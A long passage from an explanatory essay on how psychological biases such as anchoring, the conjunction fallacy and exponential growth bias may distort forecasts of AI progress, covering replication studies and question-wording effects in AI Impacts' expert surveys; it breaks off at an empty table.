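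Many experiments cannot separate overprecision from overestimation. In a typical one, people say whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and how sure they are. Someone who is too sure has overestimated her chance of being right and is also overprecise. The same problem arises if a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI system will pass a given score and it fails. She may have expected too much of AI, or she may have had a reasonable best guess and too little doubt about it. Asking her for a full range of possible scores on many questions would help to distinguish the two.

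### Anchors

Tversky and Kahneman blamed narrow ranges partly on anchoring, or starting from an initial number and adjusting it too little. Someone looking for the top of her range starts from her best guess, moves up and stops too soon. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated the effect with an irrelevant number, which they got by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

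A baseline printed in a forecasting question is more useful than a number from a wheel. Forecasters should take it into account, but they risk staying too close to it. The out-of-date baseline in AI Digest's revenue question could have lowered forecasts in two ways. Readers who multiplied it by a growth rate started from too small a number, and readers who guessed may have adjusted it too little. Epoch AI's correction, which tripled a better baseline, addresses only the first problem.

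To test for anchoring, AI Digest could have given everyone the correct baseline, then asked half whether revenue would exceed $10 billion and the other half whether it would exceed $100 billion. If the second group then gave much higher estimates, anchoring would be the likely reason, since the questions contain almost no information about revenue. Without such a test, we know only that the forecasts were too low, which is what we would expect if people anchored on the current figure for something that grows quickly.

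The way a question asks for a probability can also create an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group to set either a low or a high value for each of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Beijing, so that the true figure had a 10% chance of being below the low value or above the high one. They showed the group's median values to a second group and asked for the odds that the true figure was above the low value or below the high one. The second group should have answered 9 to 1, but their median answer was 3 to 1. The first group was too sure, since the events they had called 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average chance of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

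An AI survey can ask for the year by which human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving, or for the chance that it arrives by 2030. If asked for the year, people may stay too close to their best guess and give one that is too late. If asked for the chance, they may stay too close to 50% and so overestimate the chance of an unlikely early arrival. The same beliefs could therefore produce a later timeline with the first question than with the second.

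### Stories and lists

Anchoring may also explain why people overestimate the chance that every event in a chain will happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that Tversky and Kahneman describe, people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag with 50% red marbles or seven times in a row from a bag with 90%. Most chose the seven draws, which had a 48% chance of success. They seem to have started from the 90% and adjusted too little for the number of draws.

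A plausible story can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because they include it. Judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

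No forecaster in Istanbul saw both questions, so none contradicted themselves. People also make the error when they can compare the options directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about Mr F., a participant in a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When another group was asked about Mr F.'s heart attack and the age of an unrelated man, Mr G., only 29% made the corresponding error. The link between age and heart attacks had made the combined statement more convincing.

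Scenarios about AI contain many such links. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Step in the story | Chance, if the earlier steps happen | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates most of its AI research | 70% | 70% |
| Its progress becomes three times as fast | 60% | 42% |
| A foreign government steals the resulting model | 50% | 21% |
| The company's own government takes it over | 50% | 10.5% |

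Each step has at least a 50% chance of happening, but the chance of this exact story is only 10.5%. A reader who started from the probabilities of the individual steps and adjusted too little might estimate 30%. The theft gives the government a reason to act, so mentioning it may make the ending more believable even though it makes the story less likely. The chance of a takeover is higher than 10.5%, because the government could take over the company for another reason.

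People make the opposite error when they judge the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman expected planners to underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems for this reason. If a new data centre has 20 essential parts and each has an independent 3% chance of arriving late, the chance that at least one is late is 46%. A manager whose estimate stays too close to 3% will promise an opening date that is too early.

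The number of possibilities that a question mentions also matters. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) describes how. Under this theory, people judge descriptions of events, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. If *s*(*A*) is how much support a person can think of for description *A*, and *s*(*B*) is the support for its alternative, then

judged probability of *A* = *s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*))

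Unpacking *A* into specific cases raises *s*(*A*) because it reminds the person of cases she had forgotten or makes other cases more prominent. Unpacking *B* lowers the probability she gives *A*. In one experiment, people put the chance that a death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others judged cancer, heart attack and "other natural causes" separately, and their figures added up to 73%.

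In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues found the same effect in doctors. They described a woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half also gave probabilities for three more diagnoses. The longer list lowered the average probability of gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%. It raised the combined probability of everything except gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy from 50% to 69%.

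A list of obstacles could lower a forecast of AI progress in the same way. Suppose a forecaster would give an 80% chance that an AI system will pass some test by 2028. Then suppose the question also mentions possible shortages of chips, electricity or training data, and possible government intervention. If this list multiplied the odds of failure by as much as the longer list did in the medical experiment, her forecast would fall to 64%. The lower forecast might be better if she had overlooked these problems, but not if she had already allowed for them. A list of possible breakthroughs would raise her forecast.

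Multiplying the chances of overcoming each obstacle can lower the estimate further. Suppose AI must overcome ten obstacles and has a 90% chance with each. If they are independent, its chance of overcoming all ten is 35%. But the same general progress may help with all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that research goes well and a 20% chance that it goes badly. AI has a 98% chance with each obstacle if it goes well, and a 58% chance if it goes badly. The average for each obstacle is still 90%, but the chance of overcoming all ten is now 65%.

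Forecasts can also depend on which dates the question names. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving it, live for one to ten years, or live longer. The four averages added up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen. The problem largely disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Among medical students, the average probabilities of surviving and not surviving the hospital stay added up to 99%. If four groups of AI researchers each estimated the chance that human-level AI would arrive in a different period, their answers might also add up to more than 100%, because each group would overestimate the chance for the period it was asked about.

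### Growth that keeps doubling

People also underestimate quantities that grow by multiplication. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512. A second group saw the numbers in reverse order, and its median answer was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest.

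In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how people extend exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. One such series is a pollution index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. It grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so five years later it should be about 22,000. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarise the earlier results with a simple formula. If the true yearly factor is *e*^*b*, people answer as if it were

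*α* × *e*^(*βb*)

Here *α* is usually 1 or slightly more. *β* would be 1 if people judged growth correctly, but for most people it was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. With *α* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, the formula gives a prediction of about 400 for the pollution index, which is 1/55 of the correct value. Extending a straight line through the last two years gives 613.

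Giving people more of the series did not improve their forecasts (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*). Students did better when Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series so that the numbers fell. The median *β* rose to between 0.5 and 0.7, and the best quarter of students gave roughly correct answers. A forecaster might therefore judge AI progress better by asking how quickly the price of a fixed amount of work will fall, instead of how much work a fixed budget will buy.

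Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) studied the same error in household finance, where people underestimate how much an investment will grow. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes their definition of exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively." In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants early in the pandemic made the same error when they guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth by 46%. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people made much more accurate estimates from a graph with a logarithmic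 scale, on which steady exponential growth is a straight line.

The error grows the further ahead people look. Suppose AI systems have a time horizon of 24 hours, up from 12 hours four months ago, and that it keeps doubling every four months. Someone who extrapolates linearly would instead expect it to grow by 12 hours every four months.

| Time from now | Horizon if it keeps doubling | Straight-line guess | Guess is too low by a factor of |
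|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 192 hours | 60 hours | 3.2 |
| 2 years | 1,536 hours | 96 hours | 16 |
| 3 years | 12,288 hours | 132 hours | 93 |

The effect on dates is just as large. The horizon reaches 1,536 hours in two years if it keeps doubling, but takes 42 years on the straight-line forecast.

Real growth often slows, so some caution may reflect experience. If the horizon doubled every four months for a year and then took a full year to double again, it would stand at 384 hours after two years. The straight-line guess would be too low by a factor of four, and the forecast of continued doubling too high by the same factor. The laboratory results also come from quick guesses. Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to use formal mathematics, whereas an AI forecaster can use a spreadsheet. The AI Digest readers who multiplied revenue by too low a growth rate made a different mistake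 from treating growth as linear.

### New evidence and hindsight

A forecaster who starts with too low a growth rate may correct it too slowly as results come in. The psychologist Ward Edwards called this conservatism and studied it in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. One bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four extra red chips therefore give odds of about 30 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Edwards reported that people typically answered between 70% and 80%.

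Conservatism keeps a forecast too close to the forecaster's previous one. Her predicted dates remain too late if AI is advancing faster than she expected, and too early if it is advancing more slowly. Her successive revisions would then tend to go in the same direction, a predictable pattern that an unbiased forecaster avoids.

Other experiments show people reacting too strongly to new information. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of engineers and lawyers, and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Their answers were nearly the same whether the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. Even when a sketch revealed nothing about the person's job, they ignored the group's composition and answered 50%. An AI forecaster who makes this mistake would give too much weight to one impressive demonstration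 and too little to how often similar demonstrations have led to useful products.

People can underreact to evidence overall and still give one feature of it too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman described two samples from an urn in which two-thirds of the balls were one colour. One had four red balls and one white, and the other had twelve red and eight white. Most people found the first more convincing because a larger share of the balls were red. But the second is stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, with odds of 16 to 1 compared with 8 to 1. People also gave odds that were much too low. Similarly, four successes in five trials of a new AI system may impress a forecaster more than a longer record with a lower success rate, even when the longer record is stronger evidence.

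Hindsight bias affects how people remember forecasts once they know the outcome. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked Israeli students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and later asked them to recall their answers. For events they thought had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. In AI forecasting, someone who misremembers her old forecasts as accurate has less reason to widen her next range, and a critic who knows the outcome may think somebody else's miss was easier to avoid than it was. A dated, written record protects against the forecaster's faulty memory more than the critic's misjudgment. Hindsight bias does not make AI forecasts too early or too late.

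### The direction of each effect

| Effect | Where it would apply | Error it predicts in AI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | A team's forecast for its own project | Too optimistic if the work is hard, too pessimistic if it is easy |
| Overplacement | A company's comparison with its rivals | Too sure of its lead on easy work, too worried about being behind on hard work |
| Overprecision | Ranges and full timelines | Too narrow, with no lean towards early or late |
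| Anchoring on today's figure | Anything growing quickly | Too low, so dates are too late |
| Anchoring on a named date or target | Questions and announcements that mention one | Too close to that date or target, whether it is early or late |
| Conjunction fallacy | Detailed stories with several steps | Probability too high, so dates are too early if the story ends in powerful AI |
| Unpacking | Questions that list possibilities | Too high if they list routes to success, too low if they list obstacles |
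| Exponential growth bias | Quick guesses about steady doubling | Too low, so dates are too late |
| Conservatism | Revisions after new evidence | Too close to the old forecast |
| Neglect of past frequencies | Revisions after one striking result | Too far in the direction of that result |
| Hindsight bias | Judgements of old forecasts | No direct lean, but past misses look too avoidable |

Once the outcome of a forecast is known, anyone can find an entry in this table that seems to explain it. Anchoring, conservatism or a list of obstacles could each explain why AI Digest's readers underestimated the best score on the hacking benchmark Cybench. If they had overestimated it, an analyst could have blamed a persuasive story about AI progress or one impressive result. In *Overconfidence*, Collins similarly criticises accounts of business failures for often blaming overconfidence that nobody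 had measured beforehand.

A bias is a better explanation for a forecasting error when it predicts more than the error's direction. Exponential growth bias predicts that errors will grow as people forecast further ahead and shrink when they use a logarithmic scale. Conservatism predicts that a forecaster's successive revisions will go in the same direction. Researchers can test for anchoring and unpacking by randomly assigning people different versions of a question. The Cybench result provides no evidence of these kinds. Exponential growth bias is also an unlikely explanation for that result, because a score capped at 100% cannot keep doubling.

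## Replications and field tests of the laboratory findings

Most of the effects in that table come from experiments on students, and many published findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 findings, old and new, on 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for only 15 of them. Before using an effect to explain an AI forecast, we should know whether it replicates with new participants, and preferably also whether it persists when real money is at stake and among experienced professionals.

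### Repeating the original experiments

Anchoring and framing have replicated well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, using the same computer-based procedure in each. In the anchoring tests, people saw a number that was clearly too high or too low and then estimated a quantity such as the population of Chicago or the height of Mount Everest. The number shifted estimates significantly on all four questions in all 36 samples. Estimates from the groups that saw high and low numbers differed by 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations. The original study reported 0.9 but measured the effect differently.

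They also repeated Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose differently when they read about deaths instead of lives saved. The effect was significant in 31 of the 36 samples but about half its original size, with a gap of just under 30 percentage points between the two groups, compared with 50 in 1981.

Two other effects did not replicate. Seeing an American flag did not make people more conservative, and seeing a faint picture of banknotes did not make them more supportive of the existing social system. Results depended far more on which effect the researchers tested than on who took part, and they differed little between Americans and foreigners or between laboratory and online settings. This consistency is some reason to expect anchoring in people who forecast AI too. But most samples came from universities or from internet volunteers, and no participants were forecasting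 a subject they worked on.

Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study of prospect theory. They gave 4,098 people in 19 countries 17 of its choices, changing only the currency and the amounts. Sixteen of these choices had produced a statistically significant majority in the original study, and 15 produced one in the same direction when the researchers pooled all the countries. The exception was the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000. Most of the original participants had taken the 20% chance, but the new ones split almost evenly.

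When Ruggeri's team looked at each country separately, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The least reliable was the reflection effect, in which people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses. One test of it used two choices, one involving a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 and the other the same chance of losing 5,000. Kahneman and Tversky had compared these to lottery tickets and insurance. The expected reversal appeared in only 12 of the 19 countries and was not statistically significant among the quarter of participants who were paid to take part. These two choices are the closest in the study to a decision about a rare AI disaster.

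The replication also shows that group results can describe individuals poorly. Ruggeri's team checked 13 pairs of choices for patterns that prospect theory allows and expected utility theory does not, and participants most often showed five. A theory that predicts what most foundation directors will do may therefore be wrong about a particular director. People who had heard of loss aversion chose much as everyone else did, so knowing about the theory seems to make little difference.

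### Rare events, described and experienced

The people in these studies read the exact odds before choosing. An engineer deciding whether to let an AI system run unsupervised has usually only seen it work many times. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested whether this difference changes people's choices.

In Haifa, 100 students made choices between two options. Half read a description of each option. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, and each press drew one outcome at random from that button's option. They could press both buttons as often as they liked before choosing one for a final draw that counted. Both groups received two cents for each point they won. Each percentage below comes from 25 students.

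| First option | Second option | Took the first after reading the odds | Took the first after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Winning 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Winning 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |

Students who read the odds gave rare outcomes too much weight, roughly as prospect theory predicts, while students who sampled gave them too little. In the last row, most students who read the odds accepted a small certain loss to avoid a large unlikely one, and most who sampled took the risk.

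The samplers typically pressed the buttons 15 times in total, and 18 of the 25 students offered a 10% chance of winning 32 never saw that outcome. A small sample is more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. If many people each draw 20 times from an option with a 10% chance of some outcome, 39% will see it fewer than the expected two times, and 32% will see it more than twice.

Psychologists disagree about whether sampling error alone explains the gap between choices from experience and choices from description (Barron and Ursino, 2013, *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*). Craig Fox and Liat Hadar think it does, whereas Hertwig's team and others think that choices from experience need a theory of their own. If Fox and Hadar are right, the students weighed what they saw sensibly but saw too little. Their error would then come more from missing information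 than from bias, although someone who knows that her sample is small should allow for outcomes she has not seen.

Unlike decision weights, small samples can also distort forecasts, because someone who has never seen a failure may believe that failures are rarer than they are.

Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a parent and a doctor who disagree about a vaccine. The parent has read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. The doctor knows the same figure but has vaccinated many children and never seen a seizure. Officials and engineers may disagree about AI for the same reason. Suppose an AI agent deletes something important in one run in a thousand. An engineer who has supervised 300 runs has a 74% chance of never having seen a deletion, and may trust the agent too much. An official who has only read the figure may trust the agent too little. Her company could correct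 the engineer's impression by showing her the records of all its engineers' runs.

Nobody has experienced human-level AI or an AI catastrophe. People know of them only from descriptions, so we might expect people to give a stated 5% risk too much weight. But people also use AI every day without disaster, and may treat this as evidence that it is safe. This evidence is weak, because even if the risk of a disaster were 1% a year, ten years without one would still be 90% likely. Today's systems are also a poor sample of future ones. We therefore cannot use the description-experience gap to predict whether people worry too much or too little about AI unless we know how much they rely on descriptions and how much on experience.

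### Money and market experience

Small payments did not remove the preference for certainty. Among the students in Hertwig's study who read the odds, 64% chose a certain payoff of 3 over an 80% chance of 4. When Kahneman and Tversky posed the equivalent choice with hypothetical payoffs in the thousands, 80% chose the certain option. Real money may have weakened the effect, but 25 students are too few to tell, and the largest prize was only 64 cents.

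Trading experience can weaken the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up something they own than they would have paid to get it. Economists often explain this effect by loss aversion. In 2003 the economist John List reported an experiment at sports-card markets, where he gave people collectable items and let them swap these for others of similar value. If items are assigned at random, about half the people should want to swap. Inexperienced collectors swapped less often than that, but people who traded a lot were much less reluctant. In a later experiment with mugs and chocolate bars, experienced card traders again showed a weaker effect, so what they had learned was not limited to cards. But they had to trade often, at least eleven times a month.

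Steven Levitt and John List argued in 2007 that laboratories change behaviour in other ways. Participants know that a researcher is watching, the stakes are usually small, the setting is unfamiliar, and the people who volunteer may differ from those who make such decisions for a living. Levitt and List were mainly writing about experiments on generosity, where being watched probably matters more than it does in estimating a date.

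But some biases persist in markets. List himself found that professional card dealers tended to value a set of good cards more highly than the same set with some inferior cards added, a "more is less" error. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2003 that arbitrary numbers kept influencing what people would pay even after repeated rounds of trading. Researchers have also found large anchoring effects in courtrooms and property sales. The money managers and politicians described earlier made many of the same errors as students.

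These results differ partly because trading corrects some errors better than others. A dealer who asks too much for her cards soon notices that nobody buys them. But if an irrelevant number has raised the price she is willing to pay, the purchase goes through without any sign that she paid too much. A company that expects human-level AI five years too early may also not find out for years, and other companies in its market may be making the same mistake.

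### When experience produces skill

Forecasts of rain are a standard example of good calibration. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain learns the next day whether it rained, and she gets hundreds of such results a year. The political scientist Philip Tetlock studied experts who did not have such quick and frequent feedback. He collected their long-term predictions about politics and economics, and found that the experts were no more accurate than untrained people who read newspapers.

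*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains why experience helps in some jobs and not in others. Kahneman and Klein, who had long studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, expected to disagree about intuition but agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular signs of what will happen, and the person must have had enough chance to learn them. Nurses in one neonatal unit, for example, could recognise dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, although the nurses could not at first say how. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that people also need immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can provide accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

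Professionals can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail, and that auditors may judge a company's accounts well but be poor at spotting fraud. An AI researcher may likewise be good at guessing which experiments will work, because she runs many and soon sees the results. That experience gives her no special skill at predicting when machines will be able to do every job.

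Forecasts of benchmark scores partly meet the two conditions. There are regularities to learn, such as the steady growth of METR's time horizon, although its recent acceleration shows that such trends can change. Feedback is slow, however. AI Digest's readers waited a year for results on five benchmarks, while a weather forecaster gets more results than that in a week. AI systems may reach a benchmark's maximum score before a forecaster has learned how its scores behave. She could learn faster by making monthly forecasts on many benchmarks and scoring each one.

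Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive fare much worse. This has never happened, so nobody has been able to learn which signs precede it, and feedback on earlier milestones may not help forecasters predict it.

Even when forecasters get feedback, it can mislead them if their forecasts affect the outcome. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and infected them because he did not wash his hands between patients. Similarly, if an AI company predicts rapid progress, investors may give it billions of dollars for computing, and the resulting progress would make its executives look like better forecasters than they are.

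When the conditions are not met, a forecaster's experience and confidence are poor guides to her accuracy, but this does not make her forecasts too early or too late. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure that he could predict how each would do. The training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. People often feel confident because a story is coherent, not because the evidence for it is good.

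Forecasters can improve their accuracy by relying on calculation instead of intuition. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by professionals, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. But such formulas are based on past outcomes, so an AI forecaster can use one to project next year's benchmark scores but must still judge what score would amount to human-level AI.

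### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many of these biases are not errors. His *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991) reports an experiment in which 80 people answered several hundred questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and said how sure they were of each answer. Their confidence averaged 67%, but only 52% of their answers were right, which is the usual pattern of overconfidence. After each set of 50 questions, they also estimated how many they had got right. The average estimate was 52%, and the true figure was 53%. A second experiment with 97 people gave similar results.

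Gigerenzer argues that confidence in a single answer is different from the share of correct answers in a long series, so a gap between them does not violate the laws of probability. Many statisticians apply probability only to repeatable events. Others, such as Bruno de Finetti, also apply it to single events, but require only that a person's probabilities be consistent with one another.

These answers were flawed even by de Finetti's standard. Someone whose confidence averages 67% over 50 questions should expect to get 33 or 34 right, but these people estimated 26. They may have changed their minds by the end of each set, but their original confidence was still too high to rely on. Under any interpretation of probability, a government that plans around a forecaster's 90% estimates will suffer if only 75% of them come true.

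Gigerenzer (1996) makes a similar argument about the conjunction fallacy in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, who was active in social causes as a student, and most say she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than a bank teller. Gigerenzer points out that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and that some people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. When researchers ask how many women like Linda would fit each description, the share of people who make the error falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

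Gigerenzer also objects that the heuristics are too vague to explain anything. Psychologists attribute the error to one heuristic when people ignore how common something is, and to another when people rely too much on how common it is. In later work, he called the tendency to see biases everywhere the "bias bias". He noted that psychologists in the 1960s had concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians.

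Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that estimates of frequency can be badly wrong too. In one of their experiments, people estimated that a few pages of a novel would contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. People also broke the conjunction rule when they bet on rolls of a die, where they could not have misunderstood the word "probable". Gigerenzer answered that he had never claimed that frequencies remove every error. He wanted psychologists to explain when errors do and do not appear.

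Both sides therefore agree that the form of a question can change the answer, and AI forecasters can use this to check their confidence. Someone who has made 50 benchmark forecasts can also estimate what share of them will turn out right. If that estimate is well below her average confidence, her individual probabilities are probably too high. She cannot check her date for the arrival of human-level AI in this way, because it would be a one-off event.

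The two sides still disagree about experiments that ask different people different questions. Gigerenzer does not regard a difference between two groups as an inconsistency, since no individual has given contradictory answers. By that standard, the forecasters in Istanbul who rated a longer story as more likely were not inconsistent, and neither were the researchers in Grace's survey who gave different dates for tasks and occupations. But large groups assigned at random should hold similar beliefs on average, so a large gap between their answers shows that the question affected the answer, even if nobody reasoned badly.

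### Carrying a laboratory effect over to an AI forecast

Five questions help determine whether a laboratory effect is likely to apply to an AI forecast. The table applies them to two possible explanations: that anchoring on an old baseline made AI Digest's revenue forecasts too low, and that exponential growth bias makes specialists' dates for human-level AI too late.

| Question | Anchoring in the revenue survey | Exponential growth bias in specialists' dates |
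|---|---|---|
| Is the task the same? | Nearly. In both cases people saw a number and then estimated a quantity, but the survey's number was relevant. | No. Students made quick guesses without formal mathematics, while specialists can calculate growth. |
| Are the people similar? | Probably. Anchoring appeared in all 36 of Klein's samples and among professionals. | Doubtful. Specialists work with exponential trends regularly. |
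| Do they get the same feedback? | Yes. Neither group learned the answer before giving its estimate. | No. Specialists see new results every few months and can correct their growth rates. |
| Are the incentives the same? | Perhaps not, but paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. | No. Specialists may have reputations or investments at stake. |
| Does the effect predict the direction of the error? | Yes. The baseline was low, and so were the forecasts. | It predicts dates that are too late, but *AI 2027* expected faster progress than occurred in 2025. |

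Anchoring passes most of these checks, so it is a plausible explanation for the revenue forecasts, but confirming it would take a randomised test like the one described earlier. Exponential growth bias fails most of the checks. It could still affect some specialists, but showing this would require evidence from their own forecasts.

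## Surveys of AI researchers that varied the question

The largest collection of specialists' forecasts is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, has run four times since 2016. Her team randomly assigns researchers different versions of the same question, so a large gap between the groups' answers must come from the difference in the question.

### Who takes part

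For the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, or 15%. The 2022 survey covered two venues and had a response rate of 17%. To reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk, the invitations gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, people offered $50 replied much more often than those offered nothing, so the team offered it to everyone. According to AI Impacts, they also tested questions on volunteers who thought aloud as they answered.

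The team ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

Each respondent answers only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about HLMI, and 774 others did so about full automation of labour (FAOL), which covers all occupations rather than all tasks.

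### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a probability and a number of years. One might say that HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. Grace's team fits a gamma distribution to these points, a curve with two adjustable numbers that starts at zero and rises towards 100%. This gives a probability *F*ᵢ(*t*) that respondent *i* would assign to arrival within *t* years. The team then averages the probabilities of all *N* respondents at each date:

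*F*(*t*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey. It is not the median researcher's own date, though people often describe it that way. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 40% and 15%, the average is 50%, but two of the three think it will probably take longer.

Averaging probabilities rather than dates limits the effect of extreme answers. The team recorded "never" as 100 million years, so a single "never" among 1,714 answers would have pushed an average date back by about 58,000 years. The same answer lowers the averaged probability at any date by less than 0.06 percentage points.

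A gamma curve cannot match every set of three answers. If it passes through 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years, it reaches 90% at about 53 years. If a researcher put 90% at 200 years instead, because she thought HLMI might prove extremely hard, the curve would miss at least one of her points. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (AI Impacts, 2024), Tom Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and found that this made only a small difference to the combined forecast.

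Adamczewski also took the median probability at each date instead of the average. For the three researchers above, that would give 40% by 2047, so the even-chance date would be later. He did not think the median was clearly better, but chose it partly because it gives the same curve whether one combines probabilities at each date or dates at each probability.

### Asking for a year or a chance

Half of the respondents got what Grace's team calls the fixed-probabilities wording and stated how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half got the fixed-years wording and stated the chance that HLMI would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Each person kept the same wording throughout the survey.

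Both wordings measure the same probability curve, so the two groups should have produced similar dates. In 2023, the 50% date was roughly 2040 (17 years away) for people who gave years and roughly 2057 (34 years away) for people who gave probabilities. The headline date of 2047 depends on weighting the two groups equally. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

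Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on anchoring suggested the reverse, that people asked for a probability would stay too close to 50% and so make an early arrival look more likely. Some other effect must have been stronger here, and at least two explanations fit.

Suppose a researcher named Mei thinks HLMI has an even chance of arriving within 34 years. She also thinks it could take a century or more, so her probabilities are lopsided, and the single most likely year is well before the even-chance date. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for lopsided quantities, with median *m* and spread *σ*, the most likely year is

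*m* × *e*^(−*σ*²)

With *m* at 34 and *σ* at 0.83, the most likely time for HLMI to arrive is 17 years from now. If Mei is asked for chances, she reports them accurately, and the analysts read off a median of 34 years. If she is asked how long it will be until HLMI has an even chance, she may instead give the year that seems most likely to her. She would then say 17 years, although she believes the chance of HLMI by then is only 20%.

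But Mei could also believe that the even-chance date is 17 years away and report that belief correctly when asked about years. When asked for chances, she thinks about everything that might go wrong and hesitates to give a high probability to something that has never happened. If this cuts the odds she gives at each date by a factor of four, her answers look almost the same as before.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 40 years | Even chance after |
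|---|---|---|---|---|
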